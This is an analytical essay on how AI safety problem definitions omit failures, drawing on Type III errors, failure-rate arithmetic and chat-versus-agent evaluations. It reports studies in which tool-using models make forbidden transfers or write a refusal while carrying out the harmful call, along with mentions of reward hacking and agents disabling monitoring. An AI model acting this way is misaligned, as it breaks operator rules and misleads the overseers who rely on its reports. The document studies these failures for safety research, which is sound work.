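# Solving the wrong problem: how AI safety problem definitions leave out important failures

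## What a problem definition in AI safety decides

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. All work in the field, whether a laboratory test, a training method or a regulation, rests on a problem definition, which specifies the systems, settings, time spans, harms and people the work covers. This definition is sometimes written down but often only assumed. It determines what researchers measure, when they may stop, and which failures they don't look for. A team can therefore meet its definition in full while one of those failures happens. Statisticians call a right answer to the wrong problem a Type III error.

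### The basic vocabulary

An AI model is a computer program, usually learned from data, that turns inputs into outputs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, distinguishes a model from an AI system, which combines one or more models with parts such as a user interface or content filters. A chat model only replies to messages, while an agent plans and acts over many steps with little human oversight, for example by creating files, using websites or handing tasks to other agents.

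An evaluation is a systematic test of what a model or system can do or tends to do, and developers usually run it before release. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to provoke failures, often by searching for inputs that make a model misbehave. Here, an AI system is aligned if it acts as its designers or users intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, in which misalignment is conflict with human intentions, values or norms, and the humans may be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. A system could satisfy one of these groups and fail another, so calling it "aligned" means little without specifying which group it is aligned with.

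Two more terms, verification and validation, come from systems engineering. The Singapore glossary defines verification as checking "did I build the system right?" and validation as checking "did I build the right system?" Verification compares a system with its specification, so a system can pass verification and still do damage if the specification leaves out something important.

### Six choices

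On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) examines this crash and several other real failures to see how well the usual definitions of AI safety problems describe them. Anyone who wants to prevent another such crash first has to make six choices, and the case shows how much each one matters.

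A problem definition decides what is judged safe or unsafe. After the self-driving car accident, journalists judged the software, which had failed to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. They could also have judged the car together with its human operator, who was looking at a phone, or the company that employed the operator. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates such accidents in the US, looked at the company. It found that managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did, and it gave an "inadequate safety culture" as the cause.

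A problem definition also specifies the setting in which safety has to hold, which might be a simulator, a test track or a public road where people cross wherever they like. The time span might be the last few seconds before the impact, or the whole period in which managers let supervision lapse. The harms counted could be only deaths and injuries, or also the risk that a company imposes on a city by gathering training data on its streets. A definition might include the car's future buyers but leave out pedestrians, who never agreed to take part in a test.

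The remaining choice is who should act on the result. Engineers can retrain the detector, managers can check on the drivers, and a regulator can restrict testing on public roads. This choice tends to depend on the unit examined. Someone who examines only the software will find a software fault and hand it to software engineers, and the managers will not change what they do.

### Accidents

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) has for years been the best-known list of problems in the field. It is now part of the field's history, though *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (Šekrst, 2026) still calls it the "classic statement" of the modern problem. It is about accidents, in which a designer has a task in mind and the system built for that task produces harmful and unexpected results.

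Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where the process went wrong, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as an example. If its objective is wrong, the robot may knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way (a negative side effect), or disable its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). If its objective is right but impractical to check often, it may throw out a stray phone along with the candy wrappers (a failure of scalable oversight). If it learns by trial and error, it may put a wet mop in an electrical outlet (a failure of safe exploration). Habits that were fine in an office may also be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

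The list does cover real failures. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on an oncology adviser based on IBM's Watson. Privacy law kept the developers from using patient records, so they trained the tool on medical guidelines and journal articles instead of clinical experience. US regulators then approved a strikingly effective new drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Treatment guidelines changed, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions. Raji and Dobbe classify this under scalable oversight, which fits because the developers lacked access to what they cared about and trained on a substitute.

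The 2016 definition fits the Uber crash less well. Safe exploration covers the danger of a car that learns among pedestrians, but not managers who seldom use their own monitoring tool. The definition places the cause of an accident between the designer's objective and the machine's behaviour, so it leaves out a company's neglect of its own precautions. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a 2022 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues took a wider view of safety that included monitoring and systemic effects.

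### The user's intentions

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) reduced the alignment problem to the question of how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. In their formal version, the agent takes an action and receives an observation at each step. Its policy maps everything it has done and seen so far to probabilities over its next action. A policy solves the alignment problem if its behaviour accords with the user's intentions. To find such a policy, they proposed learning a reward function from the user's feedback and then training the agent to maximise it.

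The definition covers a single agent, serving a single user, that takes shortcuts when nobody is supervising it or disables the equipment meant to watch it. Leike and colleagues put these questions out of scope "despite their obvious importance": whose preferences an agent should follow, how to weigh several users against each other, and when an agent ought to disobey.

So this definition does not count it as a failure when an agent obeys a bad user. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives the example of a small hacking group that can break into familiar systems and then meets an unfamiliar one. An AI system explains the architecture, interprets some logs and adapts some code. Each piece of help is permissible on its own, but together they make the break-in feasible. A definition based on the developer's intentions would still leave out this failure if the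 developer's rules allowed each answer, even though the developer presumably did not want the break-in.

The word "intention" is also ambiguous, since it can mean an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome that the user would have endorsed. Großmann points out that unless someone fixes the meaning beforehand, almost any harm can later count as "unintended", and "misalignment" can then describe whatever went wrong. The time span can be left open too. Suppose an AI system in the year 2000 had invented the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, exactly as its users wished, and Transformers went on to cause severe harm decades later. That system would not be misaligned under a definition based on intentions fixed in advance, but it might be under one based on consequences, depending on when one asks.

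*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that people who use the word "alignment" often disagree about what they are trying to align. Some focus on the reliable execution of tasks, others on the observable behaviour of a language model, and others on how a general system combines narrow tasks to pursue a goal.

### Delegation

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) takes the unit of analysis to be a relationship. Economists speak of a principal-agent problem when one party, the principal, hands a task to another, the agent, as shareholders do with managers. An agent here is anyone or anything that acts for another, including a chat model. For AI, LaCroix says a problem can arise whenever (a) the system's objective differs from its principals' true objective, or (b) one side has relevant information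 that the other lacks. A system whose objective matches its principals' can therefore still fail them if they cannot check its output.

An AI system usually has many principals, and they disagree. LaCroix divides them into "shareholders", a broad group that includes developers, users and regulators, and "stakeholders", the people the system affects. The two groups overlap, but a system can serve its shareholders well and its stakeholders badly. LaCroix would therefore ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to achieve this.

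Predictive policing, software that tells police where to patrol, is the main example. Its stated aim is to reduce crime, but nobody can observe future crime, so developers train the software on past arrests, which depend heavily on where police already patrolled. Heavily patrolled districts produce more arrests, and the next version of the model sends still more patrols there. Großmann cites work by Ensign and colleagues in which this loop kept reinforcing itself even when police observed crime accurately wherever they went. A police department that receives the patrol plan it asked for may see nothing wrong. LaCroix's definition also counts the residents as principals, and they have the least power to correct the model.

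This definition also leaves out at least one kind of failure, though it is harder to find. Großmann imagines an AI system that helps a drug company optimise how a protein binds. As far as anyone knows, the work is harmless. Later a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same capability becomes useful to someone who wants to do harm. The objective was right, and neither side knew anything that the other did not, so neither of LaCroix's conditions holds. A defender could reply that the public's true objective always included safety from such pathogens, but that would let any bad outcome count as misalignment after the fact, which is the same problem that "intention" had.

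The table compares the three definitions. Where the original works set no explicit limit, as is mostly the case for time span, the entry is based on their examples.

| | Accidents (Amodei and colleagues) | User's intentions (Leike and colleagues) | Delegation (LaCroix) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit judged | One machine-learning system | One agent's behaviour | The relation between an AI system and its principals |
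| Setting | The places where the system learns and works | Any environment in which the agent acts for its user | The deployed system and the institutions around it |
| Time span | Design, training and use of that system | The steps of the task | As long as the system is in use, including its effect on later data |
| Harms counted | Harmful results that the designer did not expect | Any departure from the intention, harmful or not | Any shortfall for a principal, including lost privacy |
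| People | The designer, whose aim is the yardstick, and bystanders | One user | Developers, users, regulators and everyone affected |
| Who should act | Machine-learning researchers | Developers who train the agent | Regulators, auditors, review boards and affected communities |
| A failure it covers | A robot breaks a vase to clean faster | An agent cheats when unsupervised | Patrols keep returning to over-policed districts |
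| A failure it leaves out | Managers neglect their own safety checks | An obedient agent helps an intruder | Harm from a fact that nobody knew |

### Omissions that someone noticed

The omissions in the bottom row are hard to avoid and should not be read as blunders. Amodei and colleagues met a small version of the same difficulty with their robot. An objective that mentions only one part of the environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, and no designer can list in advance everything the robot should leave alone. They noted that a crude remedy, penalising any change at all, would also make the robot resist changes that other people make. Including everything does not solve the difficulty for a problem definition either. LaCroix's definition is the widest of the three, but LaCroix concedes that for sufficiently complex objectives nobody can measure the degree of misalignment, even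 in principle. A team that adopted this definition could not tell when it had finished, which is part of the case for narrow definitions.

Every problem definition leaves something out, so it should be judged on whether its authors noticed the omission and can defend it. Amodei and colleagues listed privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as related problems that they were not treating. They did not list how a company runs its own safety procedures, and that gap became clear only through cases like the Uber crash. For the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, all of which the 2025 edition had addressed. They argued that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest, at the frontier of AI capabilities, and that other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, assess the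 broader concerns. Readers can check the second reason by looking at whether those bodies do that work. The Singapore agenda, also by Bengio and colleagues, covers technical research on general-purpose AI and explicitly excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars. The death in Tempe would therefore fall outside its scope, but because the boundary is stated, readers who think it is wrong can argue against it.

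## The Type III error: solving the wrong problem

The idea of a Type III error, in the sense used here, comes from statistical consulting in the 1950s. The name follows on from the Type I and Type II errors of hypothesis testing.

### Errors in the answer

Suppose a developer has updated a chat model and wants to know whether the new version gives dangerous answers more often than the old one. The developer sends 1,000 requests to each version and counts the dangerous answers. Statisticians start from a null hypothesis, which here is that the two versions are equally safe. If the null hypothesis is true but the new version happens to do badly on these requests, the developer may conclude that the update made the model worse. This false alarm is a Type I error. If the update did make the model worse but the sample happens not to show it, the developer may release the model anyway. This missed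 effect is a Type II error. For a given sample size, a stricter threshold for raising the alarm makes false alarms rarer and missed effects more common, while a larger sample can reduce both.

Both errors are wrong answers to a question the developer has already chosen. If most customers will run the model as an agent with access to their files, the developer could avoid both errors and still learn almost nothing about whether the agent deletes the wrong files.

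### Kimball's engineer

In *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, Kimball (1957) described "the error committed by giving the right answer to the wrong problem". Kimball was a statistician at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and took most of the paper's examples from experience. In one, an engineer studying corrosion wanted to know the average size of some particles and how much their sizes varied.

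The engineer showed a statistician 19 numbers, running from 25.6 down to 0.7, and explained that the measurement method could not detect particles smaller than that. The statistician was busy and thought this was a standard problem, a bell curve with its lower end cut off. A reprint about truncated normal distributions seemed to solve it, and both were satisfied. But when the engineer worked through the reprint's method, the result was a value far outside the range of its table. The arithmetic was right, so the engineer reluctantly went back to the statistician.

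The 19 numbers turned out to be diameters fixed in advance, not a sample of particles. The engineer had mixed the material into a liquid and let it settle. Large particles sink faster, so each time since settling began corresponds to a particular diameter, and at that time the engineer measured the percentage of particles above or below it. These percentages were the real data, and the statistician had never seen them. Analyzing them required a different technique, probit analysis, and the undetectable small particles hardly mattered. Everything in the reprint was correct, but it dealt with a kind of data that the engineer did not have.

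Kimball blamed poor communication. The engineer had not described the method and the statistician had not asked about it, though Kimball thought the statistician had the greater duty to be careful. It was also luck that anyone noticed. With slightly different numbers, the calculation might have produced a plausible average, and the engineer would have had no reason to go back.

### Other errors with the same name

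Statisticians also use "Type III error" for a result that is wrong about which thing differs, or in which direction. Mosteller (1948), in *A k-Sample Slippage Test for an Extreme Population*, proposed a test of whether one of several populations has slipped above the rest. For example, suppose five machines should make identical parts. The tester takes a large sample from each machine, picks the sample with the largest single measurement, and counts how many of its measurements exceed everything in the other four. If the machines are all alike, the probability of a count of three or more is about 5^(1−3), or 4%, so such a count is fair evidence that some machine has slipped. But the machine that slipped may be a different one, whose sample happened to look ordinary. The tester would then correctly conclude that the machines differ but repair the wrong one. Adams and Hester (2013), in *Accounting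 for Errors When Using Systems Approaches*, quote the passage in which Mosteller called this an error of the third kind.

Wuensch (2005), in *Controlling Type III Errors*, traces the directional sense to Henry Kaiser in 1960. In the chat-model example, the developer would correctly conclude that the two versions differ but mistake the safer one for the more dangerous one. Wuensch considers this error too rare to matter in most circumstances, and *AdaStop* (2023), which presents a method for comparing AI agents that learn by trial and error, also describes it as often negligible. But Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic (2019), in *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval*, simulated comparisons between search systems and found rates as high as 2% when the test sets were small or the measure of quality was crude. They could calculate these rates because they had built the simulation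 and knew which system was better. Nobody can calculate a rate this way for Kimball's error, because it lies in the choice of question.

Another usage is closer to Kimball's. In *Safe hypotheses testing with application to order restricted inference*, Davidov (2026) applies the term to rejecting the null hypothesis when the alternative is false too. For example, a medical researcher might test "the treatment changes nothing" against "the treatment improves some outcomes and worsens none". If the treatment improves one outcome and worsens all the others, neither statement is true, but a standard test may still lead the researcher to announce a general improvement. A larger sample doesn't necessarily help, and in some of Davidov's examples the probability of this error approaches 1 as the sample grows.

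Davidov proposes first testing whether the data fit either hypothesis. If they fit neither, the researcher should revisit the assumptions. This test can reveal a badly framed question, but only if someone measured the outcomes that the framing got wrong. Kimball's statistician could not have run it because the page did not include the percentages. A safety team cannot run it either if its tests never recorded the harm.

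### The question that is easier to answer

Poor communication is only one cause. Hand (1994), in *Deconstructing Statistical Questions*, argued that many statisticians replace the researcher's question with one that is mathematically convenient. Suppose a doctor wants to know whether the next patient will do better on treatment A or treatment B. Ideally each patient in a trial would try both, but this is often impossible, for instance when the outcome is survival time. Researchers therefore give A to one group and B to another, and often compare the groups with the Wilcoxon test. Hand showed that this amounts to asking whether a random patient on A is likely to do better than a different random patient on B.

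The two questions can have opposite answers. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of patient, and higher scores are better. On treatment A they score 2, 4 and 0, and on treatment B they score 1, 3 and 5. Two out of three patients do better on A. But if we compare every score on A with every score on B, A's score is higher in only three of the nine comparisons. A large trial would correctly show that patients on B tend to score higher than patients on A, and a doctor who then prescribed B to everyone would give most patients the treatment that is worse for them.

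The doctor should not necessarily prescribe A. A health service that cares about total benefit might reasonably choose B, because the average score is 3 on B and 2 on A. Hand discusses other cases in which two questions are both legitimate. In a trial of two drugs for stomach ulcers, 11 of the 18 patients (61%) who stayed on one drug recovered, compared with 13 of 15 (87%) on the other. Another 11 patients in each group had dropped out because of side effects. Counting them as failures lowers the rates to 38% and 50%, and the gap shrinks from 26 percentage points to 12. Someone studying what the drugs do to ulcers may want the first pair of rates, while a doctor deciding what to prescribe needs to know about the dropouts.

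### A standard for the right problem

Management scholars tried to quantify Kimball's idea. Mitroff and Featheringham (1974), in *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, defined the error as the probability that someone has solved the wrong problem instead of the right one. To calculate it, they proposed describing a situation in several basic ways and examining how the probability changes with the description. Adams and Hester later placed this probability in a chain, in which a solution succeeds only if people formulate the problem correctly, analyse it correctly and then take suitable action. They noted that standard procedures give the probabilities of Type I and Type II errors, but that those of the other errors "may prove to be difficult to estimate".

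That seems too mild. A probability of solving the wrong problem requires a standard for the right one, and people disagree about the standard. In the chat-model example, there is a fact about which version gives more dangerous answers, even if nobody knows it. It is much less clear what fact could make the Uber crash a problem of pedestrian detection rather than company supervision. The answer depends partly on what a person values and partly on what they can change.

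A popular story about elevators illustrates the difficulty. In the version in *Problem Defining and the Consulting Process* (Kilmann and Mitroff, 1979), hotel guests complain about long waits. An engineer recommends faster elevators or additional ones, both very expensive. A psychologist suggests that the guests are bored, so the manager puts up mirrors for them to look at, and the complaints mostly stop. Dunn moves the story to an office building in *Problem Structuring in Public Policy Analysis*. Dunn insists that problems are not "out there" waiting for someone to discover them, but then declares the mirrors correct and every other formulation a Type III error.

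These two positions are hard to reconcile. The mirrors were the right solution if the aim was to stop the complaints cheaply. They did nothing for an employee who wanted back the ten minutes a day lost to waiting. Kilmann and Mitroff are more candid, and admit that money may be the main thing that makes a definition right in this story. So someone who accuses others of solving the wrong problem may only mean that they are not solving the one the accuser cares about.

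One way to keep the concept of a Type III error useful is to compare problem definitions with each other instead of looking for a single correct one. Kilmann and Mitroff accept that no statistic can identify the right definition and that estimates of the error will be subjective. They propose that several groups write rival definitions and then debate the assumptions behind them. *Dialectical Decision Theory*, a 1972 paper, had already proposed using conflicts over values to choose between problems. Such a comparison can show that one definition covers a harm that another leaves out, and what must be given up to cover it. The participants don't have to be neutral, but it matters who they are, because a group cannot debate an omission that all its members share.

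The other reply is to judge a definition by failures that later happened outside it. Bea, Mitroff and colleagues (2009), in *A New Approach to Risk*, do this with Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil and gas platform destroyed by fire and explosions in 1988. Engineers had studied the platform intensively beforehand and made technical improvements. Investigators traced at least 80% of the causes to people, organisations and institutions, which the engineering analysis had left out. Bea and colleagues also studied other disasters, including the failure of the New Orleans levees, and concluded that traditional analyses underestimate both the likelihood of failure and its consequences by a factor of ten or more.

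This reply answers much of the objection about standards, because people with very different values can agree that a burning platform is a failure and that the safety analysis was meant to prevent it. The reply works less well when people disagree about whether anything has gone wrong, as a police department and the residents of a heavily patrolled district might.

Hindsight is also a problem. Bea and colleagues chose cases that had ended in disaster, which left out the many platforms that engineers analysed in the same way and that did not fail. The factor of ten may be right for the systems that failed but far too high for engineering analysis in general. A missing cause also looks obvious once it has done damage, but beforehand it was one of perhaps hundreds of things the analysts could have added, and most of the others would have made no difference. Kimball noticed a bias in the opposite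 direction, because only corrected errors become known and there must be many more that nobody finds.

The fairer test is therefore whether someone could have identified the omission in advance, using the information available and reasonable effort. Uber's managers had a tool for reviewing their drivers but seldom used it, so an analyst could have found that gap before the crash. Großmann's drug company could not have known that its harmless protein research would become dangerous when a new pathogen appeared. Calling its problem definition a Type III error would blame the company for failing to predict that pathogen.

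### How much an omission matters

Balci, in *Problem Formulation*, a set of lecture slides on computer simulation, says that a Type III error also occurs when the formulated problem contains only some parts of the real one, and that the solution then becomes irrelevant. By this standard every definition in AI safety is a Type III error, since every definition leaves something out, and the accusation loses its force. A solution to part of a problem can still be worth a lot. How much it is worth depends on how often failures happen in the part left out, which a simple formula can express:

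Total failure rate = q × r_in + (1 − q) × r_out

Here q is the share of real use that resembles the tests, r_in is the failure rate within that share, and r_out is the failure rate in the rest. Suppose, using invented figures, that q = 0.8, r_in = 0.001 and r_out = 0.02. The total failure rate is then 0.0008 + 0.0040 = 0.0048, or 4,800 failures in a million uses. The table shows what different improvements would achieve.

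| Improvement | Failures per million, inside the tests | Failures per million, outside | Total | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 4,000 | 4,800 | |
| Halve r_in | 400 | 4,000 | 4,400 | 8% |
| Reduce r_in to zero | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 17% |
| Halve r_out | 800 | 2,000 | 2,800 | 42% |
| Raise q to 0.9 and make the added uses as safe as those already tested | 900 | 2,000 | 2,900 | 40% |

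A team that halved r_in could truthfully report 50% fewer failures in its tests, but users would see only about 8% fewer. Even if the team reduced r_in to zero, five-sixths of the failures would remain.

The result depends heavily on r_out. If uses outside the tests were as safe as those inside, at 0.001, halving r_in would cut the total by 40%, and the narrow definition would cover most failures. A critic who argues that a definition is too narrow therefore has to give some reason to think that r_out is high, but the tests do not measure r_out. Reports of real incidents and small trials outside the usual scope can give a rough estimate. The formula also counts all failures equally, so a team worried about rare catastrophes would have to weight each failure by the harm it does.

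All these rates depend on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 outputs from each model on 90 prompts and scored the same outputs under several definitions of failure. GPT-OSS produced gibberish in about 6% of its outputs. Gemma produced almost none, but about 14% of its outputs answered requests it should have refused. How the two models compared depended on whether gibberish, missing refusals or both counted as failures.

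### What a clean test result establishes

A developer who runs many tests and sees no failures can't conclude that r_in is zero, but can put an upper limit on it. If each test fails independently with probability r, the probability that n tests all pass is (1 − r)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for r gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. To support the figure of 0.001 used above, a team would need about 3,000 independent tests with no failures. Rewordings of the same request are not independent, so 3,000 of them would count as far fewer tests.

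Kaur (2026) applies this reasoning to AI models in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a perfect score on it limits the failure rate to about 0.6%. That limit is useful for common kinds of harm but provides little evidence about rare ones. Suppose a model does harm either once in 1,000 uses or once in 2,000. A perfect score on 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77. For rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 tests without a failure would not halve the odds of a given rate against one half as high.

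The limit holds only for cases like those tested. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which examines how to check an automated AI evaluator, recorded no false alarms across 20 components. The exact calculation gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate, close to the 15% from the rule of three. The paper says this limit is not guaranteed for kinds of component that were not in the sample.

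Suppose 3,000 clean tests have limited r_in to 0.001, and the tests cover 80% of use. The results don't limit r_out, which could in principle be as high as 1, so the coverage formula gives an upper bound on the total failure rate of 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 1, or about 20%. A million clean tests of the same kind would barely lower this bound. To lower it substantially, the team has to test the remaining 20% of use or find another reason to trust it. Even the 80% is usually a guess, because someone has to decide which uses resemble the tests.

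### Failures that belong to no single case

The formula works only if every failure belongs to a single use, which the tests either cover or don't. The Piper Alpha disaster shows how that assumption can fail. When the first explosions hit the platform, pressure in the connecting pipelines dropped. Crews on neighbouring platforms saw the drop and were being pushed to catch up on production, so they pumped more towards Piper Alpha and fed the fire. Raising output when pressure falls may be sensible on a platform considered alone, but here it was disastrous because another platform was burning.

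Now suppose that an AI agent fails only when it edits a file that another agent is using. A developer who examines the agents one at a time will find a failure rate of zero in the tested uses, and would find the same in the untested ones, so the formula gives a total of zero whatever the value of q. But 1,000 agents form 499,500 pairs, and a failure could occur in any of them.

The formula works if each group of agents counts as one case, but testing groups is slow and expensive. A developer with 3,000 failure-free tests of single agents might have only 30 of groups, and by the rule of three, the failure rate for groups could then be as high as 10%.

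Bea and colleagues propose their own formula, which has a similar difficulty. They add technical failures to failures that come directly from human and organisational factors, and measure the Type III error as the probability that an analyst leaves out the second group. But simple addition counts a failure twice if it belongs to both groups. This overlap could be large, since they also argue that the technical and human parts of a real system are almost impossible to separate.

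### Poor measures and changing use

Two other mistakes resemble a Type III error but need different remedies. One is a bad proxy, where a team has the right problem but measures it poorly. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* examines how the size of a fault affects the evaluator. A measure based on traffic through the changed part of a component predicted the results better than the more obvious measure, the share of the component's definition that had changed. This is presumably because a small change in a busy place matters more than a large one that the system rarely reaches. The researchers were right to ask about fault size and only had to replace the measure.

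The other is distribution shift, where use drifts away from the tests after release and q in the coverage formula falls. If q drops from 0.8 to 0.5 in the invented example, the total failure rate rises from 0.0048 to 0.0105, even though the model, r_in and r_out haven't changed. Even if the definition fitted the product well at release, the team needs to watch how people use the product and update its tests.

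To tell the three apart, we can imagine that the team measured everything in its definition perfectly and that people kept using the product as they did on the first day. If the failure would then show up in the results, the fault lay in the measure or the drift; if not, the definition left it out. A failure can also have more than one of these causes. For example, if a team expects its product to spread to new uses but defines safety only for the day of release, it has chosen too short a time span, and the drift that follows is partly a result of its definition.

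## Testing a model's answers instead of the system in use

The simplest way to test a chat model is to send it one request, read the reply and mark it safe or unsafe. Testers can easily do this thousands of times and compare models on the same requests, as they do with AdvBench's 520 harmful prompts. Most products give the model more than a single request. They may include tools, such as a web browser or access to the user's files, and a memory of earlier conversations, and a conversation can run to hundreds of messages. The business that builds the product, called the operator, usually adds standing instructions, called a system prompt, and sometimes filters. One user may be checking a fact while another is in distress. A test of single replies leaves all this out, so its results apply to the product only if none of it makes much difference.

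### Is safety a property of the model?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that nobody can ask whether a model is safe without specifying the context in which people will use it. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a harmful link or attachment. The email's text may contain only an urgent deadline and a request to open a file. The harmful part is the file, which the model has no access to. To be sure that a model never wrote a phishing email, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all.

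They made the same point about disinformation. A model that refused to write anything false could still summarise true news stories, and someone could add misleading context later. They cited research in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. So they wanted most defences against misuse to be outside the model, like the scanners that already check incoming email. They also wanted outsiders to lead red-teaming, because a developer who discovers that a model helps hackers, and can't prevent it, would have been better off not looking.

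The argument is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor thought it applied less strongly to accidents and other failures. They allowed exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They originally listed intimate images made without consent as an exception too, until a reader pointed out that the model has no way to determine whether the person consented. Many developers refuse all requests for nude images anyway, because this inconveniences users much less than refusing all requests to write emails would.

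In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, O'Keefe (2024) replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. This position is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's than the papers' titles suggest. One question is whether anybody can tell from the model alone that a use is safe, and another is whether the model is a good place for a safeguard. With nude images, nobody can tell from the model alone that a use is safe, but a safeguard in the model may still be worthwhile. O'Keefe is right about safeguards, but Narayanan and Kapoor have the better case on evaluations, because the first question matters more there.

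Anthropic compared its model Claude Opus 5 in its own chat product, claude.ai, with the bare model that operators receive, which has no system prompt. The safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests, both in single exchanges and over several turns. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 gave some worse responses to users who discussed suicide and self-harm, and that updating claude.ai's system prompt largely fixed this. So the same model was safer in one product than in another. But operators who build on the bare model don't get those instructions, which is a good reason to improve the model too, and Anthropic said it was working on that.

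Agents complicate the debate further. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can do harm directly, even when the request is legitimate, whereas any harm from a chat model has to pass through its user. An agent that opens attachments may know more about its context than a model that only writes emails, but there is less time to stop it. A filter can remove a harmful sentence before anyone reads it. However, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes that an email can't be filtered after an agent has sent it.

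### The same model in chat and as an agent

In 2026 several groups measured how much a model's behaviour changes when it gets tools. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) simulated a bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a ban on splitting larger sums. They gave two open models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, the same requests and rules with and without a transfer tool. Without it, Llama never gave advice that broke the rules, and Mistral did so in at most 18% of cases for any type of request. With the tool, Llama made or attempted forbidden transfers in response to 63% of the plainest requests. When the request described the transfer as an internal adjustment, the rate was 85% for Llama and 76% for Mistral. In one example, a model without tools refused to transfer $2,000 and cited the limit, but with the tool it announced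 and made two transfers of $1,000.

This is a large effect, but both models were old by 2026 and the test covered only one task. The two conditions also measure different things, since a model without a transfer tool cannot make a forbidden transfer.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six frontier models in six regulated fields, such as finance and pharmaceuticals, and collected 17,420 data points. Models sometimes refused a harmful request in their text while carrying it out with a tool. This happened 219 times even when the system prompt stressed safety, which is about 4% of cases if each of the three kinds of system prompt supplied a third of the data. The requests included deliberate attempts to get around the models' training, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

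Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, paired each harmful chat request with a version for a model that had tools. They wrote fixed rules for what counts as an unsafe tool call, such as changing a record without the required authorisation. Their main result is that, across five open models, 10% to 52% of the requests a model refused in chat led to an unsafe call when it had tools. The last column shows how often each model made unsafe calls on the requests it had not refused in chat, calculated from their published rates.

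| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls on requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls on the other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

If a chat refusal reliably predicted safe action, the third column would be close to zero. For Llama and Gemma, a refusal in chat roughly halves the rate of unsafe calls, so the chat test provides some information. For Qwen, it provides very little. Command R looks safest mainly because it seldom acts. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

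Part of the gap may come from wording, because the chat requests never mentioned tools, while the tool-use requests named a specific one. The operator's system prompt also affected the rate of unsafe tool calls on requests refused in chat. Compared with a neutral prompt, one that stressed safety lowered the rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

Two other studies suggest where the gap between a model's answers and its actions arises. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models with tools retain much of the information that a request is harmful, but turn it into a refusal less robustly. Much of the change appears as soon as a tool is available, before anyone tells the model to use it. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports that models wrote a genuine refusal in the same turn as 33.6% of their harmful tool calls.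 A tester who read only the text would have counted those turns as successful refusals.

The effect is smaller in newer models, at least on one measure. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on harmful requests paired with pictures, with and without tools for tasks such as zooming in or reading text. Tools raised every model's rate of failing to refuse on all three sets of requests, by 5.7 percentage points on average. The rate rose from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4. But these tools could only examine the picture, and the final output was still text, so the study doesn't measure how often the models would take a harmful action.

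Takehi and colleagues suspect that the original request gets lost among the tool results. Runs with more tool calls had more failures, but this is weak evidence, because refusing a request removes the need for further tool calls. Two other experiments are more informative. When they replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original picture, the failure rate stayed at about 34%, so the tool's output hardly mattered. Repeating the user's request just before the final answer reduced failures by 7.6%.

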